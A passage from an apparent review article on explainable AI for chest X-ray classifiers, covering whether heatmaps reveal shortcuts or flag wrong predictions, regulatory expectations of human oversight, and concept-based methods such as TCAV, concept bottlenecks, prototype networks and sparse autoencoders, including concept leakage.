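A map with randomly placed heat would score about 0.1. Heat outside the artifact does not lower the score, because the classifier may be using the heart as well. The second measure was the correlation between the maps with and without the artifact. This correlation should be low if the artifact changed the prediction.

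Of the five methods applied to an ordinary ResNet-50, SHAP did best. It was excellent at finding tags, probably because its superpixels could cover a small tag completely, but it struggled with the vertical lines. The gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, did poorly. Guided backpropagation highlighted the artifact's location about equally whether or not the classifier had learned to use the artifact. LIME and Gifsplanation, which alters the image, also did worse than SHAP.

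Attri-Net gave the most balanced results and was the only method to show the vertical lines clearly. It is a different kind of classifier that first makes a map for each disease and then calculates its score from the maps. Sun and colleagues developed Attri-Net themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Even so, their results are a good reason not to rely on Grad-CAM alone when checking for shortcuts.

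The measures also assume that the person checking knows where the artifact is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when that person doesn't suspect an artifact. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand and knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on a signal if adding it to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to the target class. They counted a model as normal if that figure was below 10% for every signal.

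The heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew which visible signal to look for and had images that contained it. The blur was much harder to detect. When they examined only images without the planted signal, no method reliably distinguished the defective models from normal ones. A heatmap can't highlight a hospital tag that isn't in the image, so in an ordinary review, reviewers who happen to choose radiographs without tags may see sensible maps from a classifier that would fail on images with them.

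Heatmaps also highlighted a planted signal in models that didn't depend on it. A heatmap that highlights a tag in the image therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the tag as a shortcut, but it is a reason to test whether the model does.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. Only some were warned about possible shortcuts. Each saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a SmoothGrad heatmap, a measure of how much the model relied on named concepts, or a list of influential training images. Without a warning, none of the explanations helped participants detect the shortcut. With a warning, only the concept measure helped, and only for visible signals. Radiologists reading chest radiographs might do better because they know what belongs in the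 picture, but this experiment didn't test that.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measured how much information explanations contain about a model's reliance on a planted signal. It found that they often contain a substantial amount, but in a form that people usually can't perceive. Software that analyzes many explanations together might therefore detect the reliance, even if a reviewer who sees them one by one can't.

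### Training with radiologists' outlines

If a heatmap reveals a shortcut, one tempting remedy is to train the network until the heatmap looks right. This is explanation-guided training. Suppose $m$ is 1 inside a radiologist's outline and 0 outside it. A method called GradMask adds a penalty for gradients outside the outline to the usual training loss $\mathcal L_{\text{clf}}$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{clf}}+\lambda\left\lVert\frac{\partial|\hat y_0-\hat y_1|}{\partial x}\odot(1-m)\right\rVert_2$$

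Here $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$ are the network's outputs for the two classes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network needs the outline only during training.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, compared this penalty with several alternatives. One of them, ActDiff, makes no use of a heatmap. It shuffles the pixels outside the outline and penalizes any difference between the network's internal features for the shuffled image and for the original:

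$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{clf}}+\lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{shuffled}})-o(x)\rVert_2$$

In the first test, the network had to tell whether an artificial image contained one cross or two, but a small box in a bottom corner also indicated the answer. In the validation images, the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network learned to use the box, and its AUROC fell to 0, meaning that it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross images wrongly. ActDiff learned the intended task. The gradient penalties stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and the network never reached the best performance.

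For these images, performance was better when the maps matched the crosses more closely. The exception was another network, which the researchers trained only on images with the surroundings shuffled, so it could not learn what the box meant. It classified new images well, but its integrated gradients still highlighted the box, so anyone judging by the map would have rejected a network that had avoided the shortcut.

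Viviano and colleagues then used medical images in which the disease was correlated with the hospital or the X-ray view, and changed that correlation from training to testing. Training with outlines generally improved performance on the test images. But the networks whose heatmaps moved closest to the outlines didn't reliably generalize best, so a better heatmap couldn't replace a test on new data.

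One reason may be that a shortcut isn't always outside the outline. Penalizing a model for using the surroundings doesn't stop it from relying on a drain inside the outline of a pneumothorax, or on image processing that changes the brightness of the whole film. The penalty can also discourage the model from using real evidence. For example, the definition of cardiomegaly depends on the width of the chest, which a radiologist's outline of the heart leaves out.

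*Attri-Net* (2024) gives a more encouraging example. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to CheXpert images of cardiomegaly. The text appeared clearly in the model's overall explanation for that finding and faintly in the explanation for edema, which often occurs in the same patients. After guided training, the text disappeared from the explanations. Because Attri-Net calculates its predictions from its maps, this is stronger evidence that the model stopped relying on the text than a similar change in a Grad-CAM heatmap would be. Still, the direct test is to add the text to new radiographs and see whether the scores change.

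### Checks that need no explanation

Subgroup testing is often the easiest check when researchers already suspect that a model relies on a particular feature. They measure performance separately for patients with and without it, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a stricter version. In its training data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, while 75% of those without one had no drain. Its test sets had equal numbers of all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain status. Drain detection alone gives an AUROC of 0.5 on these test sets, so a classifier that depends on drains can't benefit from them.

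CheXpert doesn't record drains, so the researchers trained a drain detector on a labeled subset. The detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on only 60 images. The researchers kept only the radiographs with very high or very low drain scores, so the test may leave out faint or partly hidden drains.

A difference between subgroups can also arise without a shortcut, because one demographic group may have more of the findings that are difficult to detect. To rule this out, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels. *Slicing Through Bias* similarly compares men and women again after making drains equally common in both.

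Subgroup testing also can't find a problem with a feature that nobody recorded, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out. Software can look for unknown subgroups by clustering the network's internal features. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on pneumothorax cases, drains were present in 17% of cases in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. The method was much less useful on their bone radiographs. A more general difficulty, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes*, is that training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variations in the image. A difference in image quality could then cause errors without producing a separate cluster.

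External validation can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut without anyone having to guess the shortcut in advance. It did so for both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 classifiers, but it works only if the shortcut fails at the new hospital. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a classifier that detects drains could perform well at many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues similarly warn that external validation could miss shortcuts based on patients' sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, because networks could still recognize both at a new hospital.

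A drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut, because labels and patients differ between hospitals. To test whether differences in labels explained the drop, DeGrave and colleagues counted COVID-19 cases as positive only when a radiologist had noted signs of the disease on the image, but the drop remained.

The most direct check is to change the suspected feature, leave the rest of the radiograph alone, and measure how much the classifier's output changes. *RoentMod* (2025) makes this argument for its own tool, which edits findings into real radiographs. It also suggests that classifiers trained on many findings may use one disease as a clue to another. For example, a classifier might raise its score for cardiomegaly because it has detected an effusion. That shortcut would be especially hard to notice on a heatmap, since the highlighted area would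 contain a real abnormality.

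## Can a heatmap warn that a particular prediction is wrong?

A developer looking for shortcuts in a classifier can examine thousands of radiographs, while a doctor has to judge a single patient's flag from one heatmap. Developers show doctors heatmaps partly because they assume that a doctor will notice when the map highlights an irrelevant area and will then distrust the flag. People made this assumption before anyone had tested it well, and official guidance already relies on it.

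### Who relies on a watchful reader

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a consensus guideline based on consultation among 117 experts from 50 countries, includes explainability as one of its six principles. It states that explainability lets users understand a tool's limitations and "intervene when necessary". An explanation can only help them do this for a single prediction if it looks different when the tool is wrong.

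In their guideline, Lekadir and colleagues tell developers to settle with users whether a tool needs explanations. If it does, developers should test by computer whether the explanations are correct, and then test with users whether they affect clinical performance. One problem they list is an explanation that unreasonably increases the user's confidence in the AI's result.

European law also relies on the reader to judge the output. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, including the ability to disregard an output. Neither article mentions heatmaps, but offering one is an obvious way for a manufacturer to try to meet these requirements.

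These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, moved the start date for AI in products already under EU safety law to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A system on the market before then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission had wanted to exempt medical devices from most of these requirements. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, Parliament and Council refused in the Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Commission can still limit particular duties where a sector's own law has equivalent ones.

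### Can an explanation vouch for one patient?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that a heatmap can't warn that a particular prediction is wrong. They reviewed the main explanation techniques and described failures that could lead to a wrong decision about an individual patient. They recommended rigorous validation, inside and outside the hospital that supplied the training data, as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. They also cautioned against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

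A heatmap method that is right most of the time can be enough for a developer, but a doctor assessing an individual patient would need to know that this patient's map shows what the classifier relied on. Even then, the map would help only if the classifier's flagged findings were correct more often when the map looked sensible. A classifier can respond to the right area of lung and still misclassify it.

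*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) collects arguments from both sides. Some critics say that explanations of a network with millions of parameters are superficial. One reply is that the ideal gas law is also a gross simplification, since it treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, yet it explains why a sealed can may burst in a fire. Perhaps a simplified account of a network can also explain its behavior.

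That is a good answer to the charge that simplified explanations explain nothing, but it is less helpful with an individual patient. Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures, but nobody has a comparable rule for telling which heatmaps to believe.

Other defenders say that the need for explanations depends on the context. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024) summarizes this view, in which decisions with greater consequences need more justification, but a region with few specialists might reasonably accept an unexplained tool if it would otherwise have none. This is a sensible position on when to demand explanations, but it doesn't bear on whether a heatmap can expose an error.

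*Explainable AI in Healthcare* calls explainability a clinical and ethical imperative even though explanations may be unstable or misleading, and relies on a supervising clinician to compensate for these flaws. This seems circular, because the clinician would have to recognise which explanations are misleading. Experimental evidence cited in *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) suggests that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. A randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations didn't offset the harm from a biased model.

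Before asking whether readers notice the warning, one can ask whether the maps contain one. That question doesn't need any readers.

### Putting a number on "the wrong place"

Chapagai and colleagues tried to answer this question with their DenseNet-121 and vision transformer. They used 25,554 test radiographs: 21,834 from the NIH, which also supplied the training data, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi. Each radiograph counts once for every finding that the site's labels cover, which gives 303,768 decisions per network. There were plenty of errors to detect, since between 47% and 66% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

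To score a heatmap, software outlines the lungs and heart, wraps a single region $R$ around them and extends it into the lower corners of the chest, where fluid collects. With $L(u)$ for the heat at pixel $u$ and $\Omega$ for the whole image, the anatomical enrichment is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{u\in R}L(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u\in\Omega}L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

Suppose the chest region covers 60% of the image and holds 90% of the heat. Then $E$ = 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Heat spread evenly over the image gives 1, and heat entirely inside the chest gives the maximum, here 1.67. Dividing by area corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. Without it, a tightly cropped film would get a better score for the same behaviour.

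This score is a crude stand-in for a radiologist's judgment. It is correctly low for a map centred on a metal marker in the corner, but it can be high for a map that highlights the wrong lung.

The rival signal is the classifier's own confidence. Chapagai and colleagues measured this mainly by the decision margin, the distance between the score $p$ and the flagging threshold $t$ on the logit scale:

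$$m=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A score of 0.5 has a log-odds margin of 0.85 if the threshold is 0.3, but only 0.20 if the threshold is 0.45, so the same score can be well above the threshold for one finding and only just above it for another. The scores for each radiograph and its mirror image were also compared, since a large gap suggests an unstable prediction.

They fixed three hypotheses before the analysis:

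- **Shift**: heatmaps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- **Separation**: correct flags have higher enrichment than false alarms.
- **Added value**: enrichment improves error detection at a new hospital when added to confidence.

The measure of error detection is again an AUROC, but this time for telling correct decisions from wrong ones.

### Wrong flags had sensible maps

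The DenseNet's heat was nearly always concentrated on the chest. Median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of flags had enrichment below 1. A doctor who relied on heat outside the chest as a warning would hardly ever have been warned, though about half to two-thirds of the flags were wrong.

The table gives the AUROC for telling correct flags from false alarms. The last column shows how much adding enrichment changes the AUROC of a detector that already uses the margin and the mirror-image check.

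| Network and site | Enrichment | Margin | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to chance in every case except the DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there the margin did better. The margin's scores of 0.61 to 0.69 are also weak, since they mean it ranks a correct flag above a false alarm about two times in three.

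Chapagai and colleagues combined the signals in a logistic regression, which they fitted on half of the NIH test patients and tested on the other half and at the two new sites. The 95% confidence intervals for the change from adding the heatmap's enrichment all stayed below 0.011, so adding it would correct the ranking of at most about one extra pair in a hundred.

In Hanoi, the DenseNet raised 1,160 flags, of which 656 were wrong, a false-flag rate of 0.566. Suppose the hospital has time to follow up only half of them. A random 580 would include about 328 false flags. Keeping the 580 with the largest margins would reduce that to about 244, a rate of 0.421. Keeping the 580 with the highest enrichment would reduce it to about 292, a rate of 0.503.

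Enrichment helped in Hanoi, but only about 40% as much as confidence. Discarding the less confident half of the flags also loses about 168 of the 504 correct ones. Enrichment did worse at the NIH, where keeping the half with the highest enrichment gave a false-flag rate of 0.648, slightly worse than the 0.636 for keeping every flag.

Enrichment carried information that confidence did not, but that information did not help identify wrong predictions. Although a DenseNet's class activation map sums to the logit, apart from constants, enrichment measures where the heat lies, not how much there is. For flags, it was almost uncorrelated with the margin. It probably did not help because a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for the finding, and this evidence is usually in the chest, just as it is for a correct flag.

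### The relation reversed between hospitals

Adding the heatmap made the error detector worse for the DenseNet in Hanoi (−0.023, with a confidence interval entirely below zero). At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the regression learned a small negative weight for enrichment (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be correct, so the negative weight shifted the detector's predictions in the wrong direction.

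Enrichment also rose when computed from LIME and SHAP, so the use of Grad-CAM does not explain the increase. On samples of up to 500 radiographs per site, it rose from 0.496 at the NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP.

Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. In Hanoi, for example, the DenseNet flagged infiltration (an old, vague term for hazy density in the lung) 195 times, but only 58 radiographs had it, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong. Infiltration flags also had a low median enrichment of 1.33, against 1.94 for cardiomegaly. Pooling the two findings makes low enrichment look like a sign of error, even if it can't separate wrong infiltration flags from correct ones.

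The results for individual findings support this explanation. Chapagai and colleagues looked at every combination of finding and site with at least 20 correct and 20 wrong flags. For the DenseNet, enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 combinations, and the margin beat chance in 14. For the transformer, enrichment beat chance in none of the 23 combinations, and the margin did so in 18.

Other differences between the datasets may have contributed. The NIH labels come from text mining, so some of the NIH "false alarms" are probably correct predictions, with good heatmaps, of findings that the labels missed. The Hanoi films were all taken with the beam passing from back to front, while almost two in five NIH films were taken from front to back.

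A hospital could refit the detector with its own labeled cases. When Chapagai and colleagues did this in Hanoi, the weight for enrichment became positive (+0.348), but the gain of 0.009 was still indistinguishable from zero.

The maps changed between hospitals, as the shift hypothesis predicted. For the DenseNet, concentration on the chest fell for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose for none. For the transformer, it rose for some findings and fell for others. A hospital that tracked enrichment over thousands of patients might notice that something had changed, but it couldn't tell from this whether the decisions had got worse.

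### Missed findings

A doctor also needs to know when the classifier has missed a finding. The DenseNet's enrichment was informative here, but in the opposite direction from the one expected, because maps were more concentrated for missed findings than for correct negatives. The AUROC was 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi, all below the 0.5 expected by chance. These are near misses, in which the evidence in the chest fell just short of the threshold.

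Reversing the enrichment score changes its AUROC in Hanoi from 0.221 to 0.779, which is decent but lower than the margin's 0.842. At Stanford, the reversed score reaches 0.700, about the same as the margin's 0.697. The heatmap helped only with missed findings. After refitting with Stanford's labels, adding enrichment raised the AUROC for these by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. The DenseNet also gained 0.024 in Hanoi.

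The gains depended on local labels, because the detector fitted at the NIH gave enrichment almost no weight for findings the DenseNet missed. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital should use such labels to reset thresholds and confidence scores. They are probably right, given how many edema cases the old thresholds missed at Stanford. It would also be odd to ask a doctor to distrust a negative result because its heatmap looks good.

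The study is a preprint, and it tests only one summary of each heatmap. Another measure, such as disagreement between explanation methods, might be a better warning. The analyses by finding and the local refits came after the planned ones, so they are exploratory. The main limitation is that no radiologist looked at the maps. A radiologist who saw "effusion" beside a bright patch at the top of the lung would know that something was wrong, but enrichment would not show it.

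### A real abnormality with the wrong name

A study of false alarms in VinDr-CXR comes closer to that situation because it compares heatmaps with the boxes radiologists drew rather than with the whole chest. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) made 1,528 integrated-gradients maps from three networks, two convolutional and one transformer. Even for correct predictions, at most 15% of the heat fell inside the boxes.

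In false alarms where the network named the wrong finding, the heat was concentrated on real abnormalities more than chance would predict (by 9.8%, with a p-value far below 0.001). In such a case, a doctor who checks the highlighted area finds disease there, which seems to confirm the network's label even though the label names a different finding. The map may still help by leading her to an abnormality she can name herself, but it doesn't warn her that the label is wrong.

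Zain and colleagues also classed each missed finding as "attentive" if the heatmap highlighted it and "blind" if it did not. For the transformer, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of cardiomegaly. That fits the near misses at the three sites above, though the two studies measured different things.

They conclude that overlap with a radiologist's box shouldn't count as evidence that a diagnosis is correct. But their evidence comes from one dataset, and their rule for choosing maps excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis. The DenseNet also narrowly failed the weight-randomization test, with a correlation of 0.512 between its maps before and after randomization.

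### What to use instead

The classifier's confidence is the obvious alternative to a heatmap, and it requires no extra computation. In the three-site study, keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the false-flag rate by 6 to 14 percentage points for both networks at every site.

More elaborate confidence scores may not do much better. Chapagai and colleagues cite a large 2026 evaluation by Steinmetz and colleagues as evidence that no score consistently beats simple baselines on biomedical images when the data change in realistic ways. They also cite Ademola and Bodhani (2026), who combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which chest radiographs to pass to a human. The gains were marginal, even though the test used a single dataset and did not involve a new hospital.

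A model's confidence scores can become less reliable when it is used on outside data. Mamun and colleagues (2026) found that calibration, the match between a model's scores and how often it is right, got worse on such data, while the share of heat inside the lungs stayed largely stable. A hospital monitoring the heatmaps would therefore have seen little change.

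## Do explanations in clinical concepts match the model's reasoning?

A heatmap can highlight a real abnormality without showing that the classifier has mislabeled it. An explanation in clinical concepts is easier to check because each concept is a named feature, such as "blunted costophrenic angle", that a doctor can look for on the X-ray. If the classifier lists "pleural line visible" and she can't find a pleural line, she has a specific reason to doubt the prediction. But the list explains the prediction only if each concept's score reflects whether that feature is present and the classifier used those scores to make the prediction.

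### A direction for each concept

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues published testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for analyzing a classifier that is already trained. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a pneumothorax classifier responds to chest drains. She collects radiographs with drains and a random set of others, runs them all through the network, and records the activations $h(x)$, the numbers that one chosen layer produces for each image. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to this linear classifier's boundary and points toward the drain side.

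The next step is a directional derivative, the rate at which the pneumothorax logit changes as the activations move along $v$:

$$D(x)=\nabla_h z_c(x)\cdot v$$

In a layer with only two numbers, a gradient of (2, −1) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "drain" raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of pneumothorax radiographs for which $D(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 means such a step would raise the logit for 90% of them. The score uses only the sign of $D(x)$, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

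When a layer has thousands of numbers, a linear classifier can separate almost any two small sets of images, so even a meaningless set produces a direction. The developer therefore repeats the procedure with many random comparison sets, and also computes scores for directions that separate one random set from another. If the scores for drains don't differ significantly from the scores for these random directions, she discards the result.

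TCAV scores also depend on the choice of layer. In the DenseNet described earlier, the logit is a weighted sum of the final averages, so its gradient with respect to those averages is the same for every radiograph. A TCAV score computed there can only be 0 or 1, even for a random direction. Scores from an earlier layer are more informative.

TCAV can find a shortcut that a heatmap can't distinguish from the disease, because the drain and the collapsed lung get separate directions even when they appear in the same part of the image. The dog-breed experiment used this kind of concept measure, and it helped the forewarned participants. However, the direction reflects everything the example images have in common. If most of the drain images are bedside films, the drain direction partly represents "bedside film". The score also describes a whole class of images, so it can't explain why the classifier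 flagged a particular patient.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, extended the idea to single patients. They train a probe $q$, a small model that predicts the concepts from the activations $h$. A user then supplies the concept values $c'$ that she believes are right, and the software looks for new activations $h'$ that match them while staying close to the old ones:

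$$\min_{h'}\ \lambda\,\mathcal L\big(q(h'),c'\big)+d(h,h')$$

The rest of the network computes a new prediction from $h'$. This tests whether the classifier uses the concept, since editing a concept that the probe can detect but the network doesn't use should have little effect on the prediction. The main worry is that the edited activations may be unlike any that a real radiograph would produce.

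### A bottleneck between image and finding

In a concept bottleneck model, one part scores a fixed list of concepts from the image, and a second part predicts the finding from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues published this type of model in its current form in 2020.

Take a pneumothorax model with two concepts. The first stage gives "pleural line visible" a score of 0.9 and "lung markings absent" a score of 0.8. (Lung markings are the fine shadows of blood vessels, which stop at the edge of a collapsed lung.) The second stage has weights of 2 and 1.5 and a bias of −2:

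$$z=2\times0.9+1.5\times0.8-2=1.0,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.0}}=0.73$$

A radiologist looks at the film, decides that the supposed pleural line is a skin fold, and sets the first concept to 0. The logit becomes 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 and the probability falls to 0.31. With a flagging threshold of 0.5, the model no longer flags the film.

The concept scores here are part of the calculation, unlike a written rationale, which the model produces as text. The contributions of 1.8 and 1.2 plus the bias add up exactly to the logit, but they explain only the second stage. The first stage is an ordinary deep network, and its score of 0.9 for "pleural line visible" may be based on a chest drain instead of a pleural line.

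Laguna and colleagues measure how much corrections help by the average drop in prediction error. With $\mathcal L$ for the error, $\hat c$ for the predicted concepts and $g$ for the second stage, they define *intervenability* as

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(g(\hat c),y)-\mathcal L(g(c'),y)\big]$$

In the example, the radiologist's correction lowers the log loss from 1.31 to 0.37 if the patient has no pneumothorax, but raises it from 0.31 to 1.17 if the line was real and the radiologist was wrong. A model that responds strongly to corrections will therefore also respond strongly to mistaken ones.

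Laguna and colleagues found that, on chest radiographs, ordinary networks fine-tuned to respond to concept corrections became more responsive to them than concept bottlenecks. The usual test sets concepts to the values recorded in the dataset, which for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert come from reports. It shows what someone with perfect information could achieve by correcting concepts, which may be much more than a busy radiologist would.

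### Comparing a patient with stored examples

Prototype networks explain a prediction by resemblance. XProtoNet, which Eunji Kim and colleagues published in 2021, learns a few prototypes for each finding on chest radiographs. For prototype $j$, the network predicts a map $M_j$ of where the matching sign would be in the new radiograph. It uses the map to pool the feature vectors $F(u)$ from those places, compares the result with the stored prototype $p_j$, and adds up the weighted similarities:

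$$s_j=\cos\Big(\sum_u M_j(u)F(u),\ p_j\Big),\qquad z_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,s_j$$

If two prototypes have similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 and weights of 3 and 2, the logit is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0. Each prototype corresponds to an area in a real training radiograph, so the doctor sees the two areas side by side.

Nobody has to label concepts in advance for a prototype network. But the prototypes have no names, so the reader has to guess what the stored area and the matching area of the new X-ray share. If the stored area shows a collapsed lung with a drain beside it, the network may be matching the drain rather than the lung. The network also measures resemblance in its own feature space, where two areas can be close for reasons that no radiologist would notice.

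### Finding features first and naming them later

A sparse autoencoder also starts without a list of concepts. It takes the activations $x$ from inside a trained model and rewrites them as a much longer list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild $x$:

$$f=\text{Top}_k\big(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

$\text{Top}_k$ keeps only the $k$ strongest features. The hope is that a feature active in only a few places will stand for one recognisable thing.

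In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) applied the method to MAIRA-2, the report-writing model from the Hyderabad audit. They took activations from the middle of its language model while it processed radiographs and reports from MIMIC-CXR. The autoencoder turned each activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, into 16,384 features, of which about 256 were active at a time.

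GPT-4o then wrote a description of each feature after reading text from examples that activated it strongly and examples that didn't activate it at all. Bouzid and colleagues didn't show GPT-4o the radiographs because they doubted that it could read them reliably. To test each description, they had a language model use it to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The F1 score of those predictions was the interpretability score.

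Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The highest-scoring features were specific, such as chest tube placement or removal (0.96) and a winding or calcified aorta (0.89). Even 0.75 is only modestly above the 0.67 that a judge would score on a balanced test by always answering yes, although Bouzid and colleagues treat 0.5 as random performance. They also found that recall was consistently higher than precision, so the features' names tended to be too broad.

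A name that predicts when a feature is active doesn't show what the feature does. To test a feature's effect, Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 by adding the feature's direction to its activations at every step as it wrote a new report. They then had a language model judge what had changed. In one report, steering with the feature named after pleural effusion added a small left effusion, as it should, but also replaced a possible infection with possible atelectasis.

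Overall, steering caused more unrelated changes than intended ones. For any single feature, at most 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way, and about 35% of reports across all features didn't change at all. Steering with a feature named "immediate notification of findings by telephone" added a pneumothorax to a report that had ruled one out. The method, the names or the judge could be at fault. Whatever the cause, doctors can't yet rely on the names to learn why MAIRA-2 reported a finding.

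### When a score carries more than its name

Training ties each score in a concept bottleneck to a named concept, but the first stage can also encode extra information in the score's exact value. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it can make the model less transparent than it looks.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 50 have a pneumothorax and none has an enlarged heart. The true value of "enlarged heart" is 0 for every patient, so it carries no information about pneumothorax. Of the 50 patients with a pneumothorax, 40 have a chest drain, and nobody else does. The network scores "enlarged heart" at 0.10 when there is a drain and 0.02 when there isn't. With a cutoff of 0.5, its prediction for this concept is correct for all 100 patients. Yet a second stage that gives this score a large weight can use it to identify 40 of the 50 pneumothoraces.

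Corrections then cause errors as well. If a radiologist makes the seemingly harmless change of "enlarged heart" from 0.10 to 0, this erases the drain signal and lowers the pneumothorax score.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't lower accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines the kind in the example as task leakage. It occurs when the predicted concept $\hat C$ carries more information about the label $Y$ than the true concept $C$ does:

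$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Without the score, the uncertainty about pneumothorax in the example is 1 bit. A score of 0.10 removes this uncertainty. Of the 60 patients with a score of 0.02, 10 have a pneumothorax, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the score provides 0.61 bits of information about pneumothorax, while the true concept provides none.

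*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* measures leakage through performance instead. Starting with the concepts whose true values correlate least with the label, it checks whether the predicted scores allow better predictions of the label than the true values do. Estimating the leaked information directly is harder. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their estimate depended on the type of classifier used to make it, and they tested it mostly on synthetic data.

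A low leakage score isn't proof of transparency either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the excess information about the label for four designs. It was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer concept representations, and 0.002 for a fourth, called ECBM. The fourth scored near zero because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept list may have little to do with its decision. (These figures come from a single training run of each design.)

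The simplest way to address leakage is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the second stage uses it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls these hard concept bottlenecks an ad hoc limit on the information that gets through. Rounding removes the drain signal from "enlarged heart", since 0.10 and 0.02 both become 0, but it also removes real uncertainty. In the pneumothorax example, the scores of 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1, and the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.82. Scores of 0.51 would have given the same result. Rounding also can't help if the first stage scores "pleural line visible" above 0.5 whenever it detects a drain.

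Another option is to train the second stage separately from the first, on true concept values. Its training data then doesn't contain the small variations in the scores, so it can't learn to use them. Training both stages together directly favors scores that carry whatever information improves the final prediction.

Leakage often improves accuracy because the concept list is incomplete. Some designs therefore add a side channel, a second route from the image to the prediction that bypasses the concepts. Less extra information then has to pass through the concept scores, but the information in the side channel isn't labeled with any concept. In the pneumothorax example, setting both concepts to 0 lowers the probability to 0.12. If a side channel adds 1.5 to the logit, the probability would still be 0.38 after the radiologist rejects both concepts.

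### Who decides that a concept is present?

All these checks compare predicted concepts with labels treated as true, but software usually extracts those labels from text, as it does most labels for findings.

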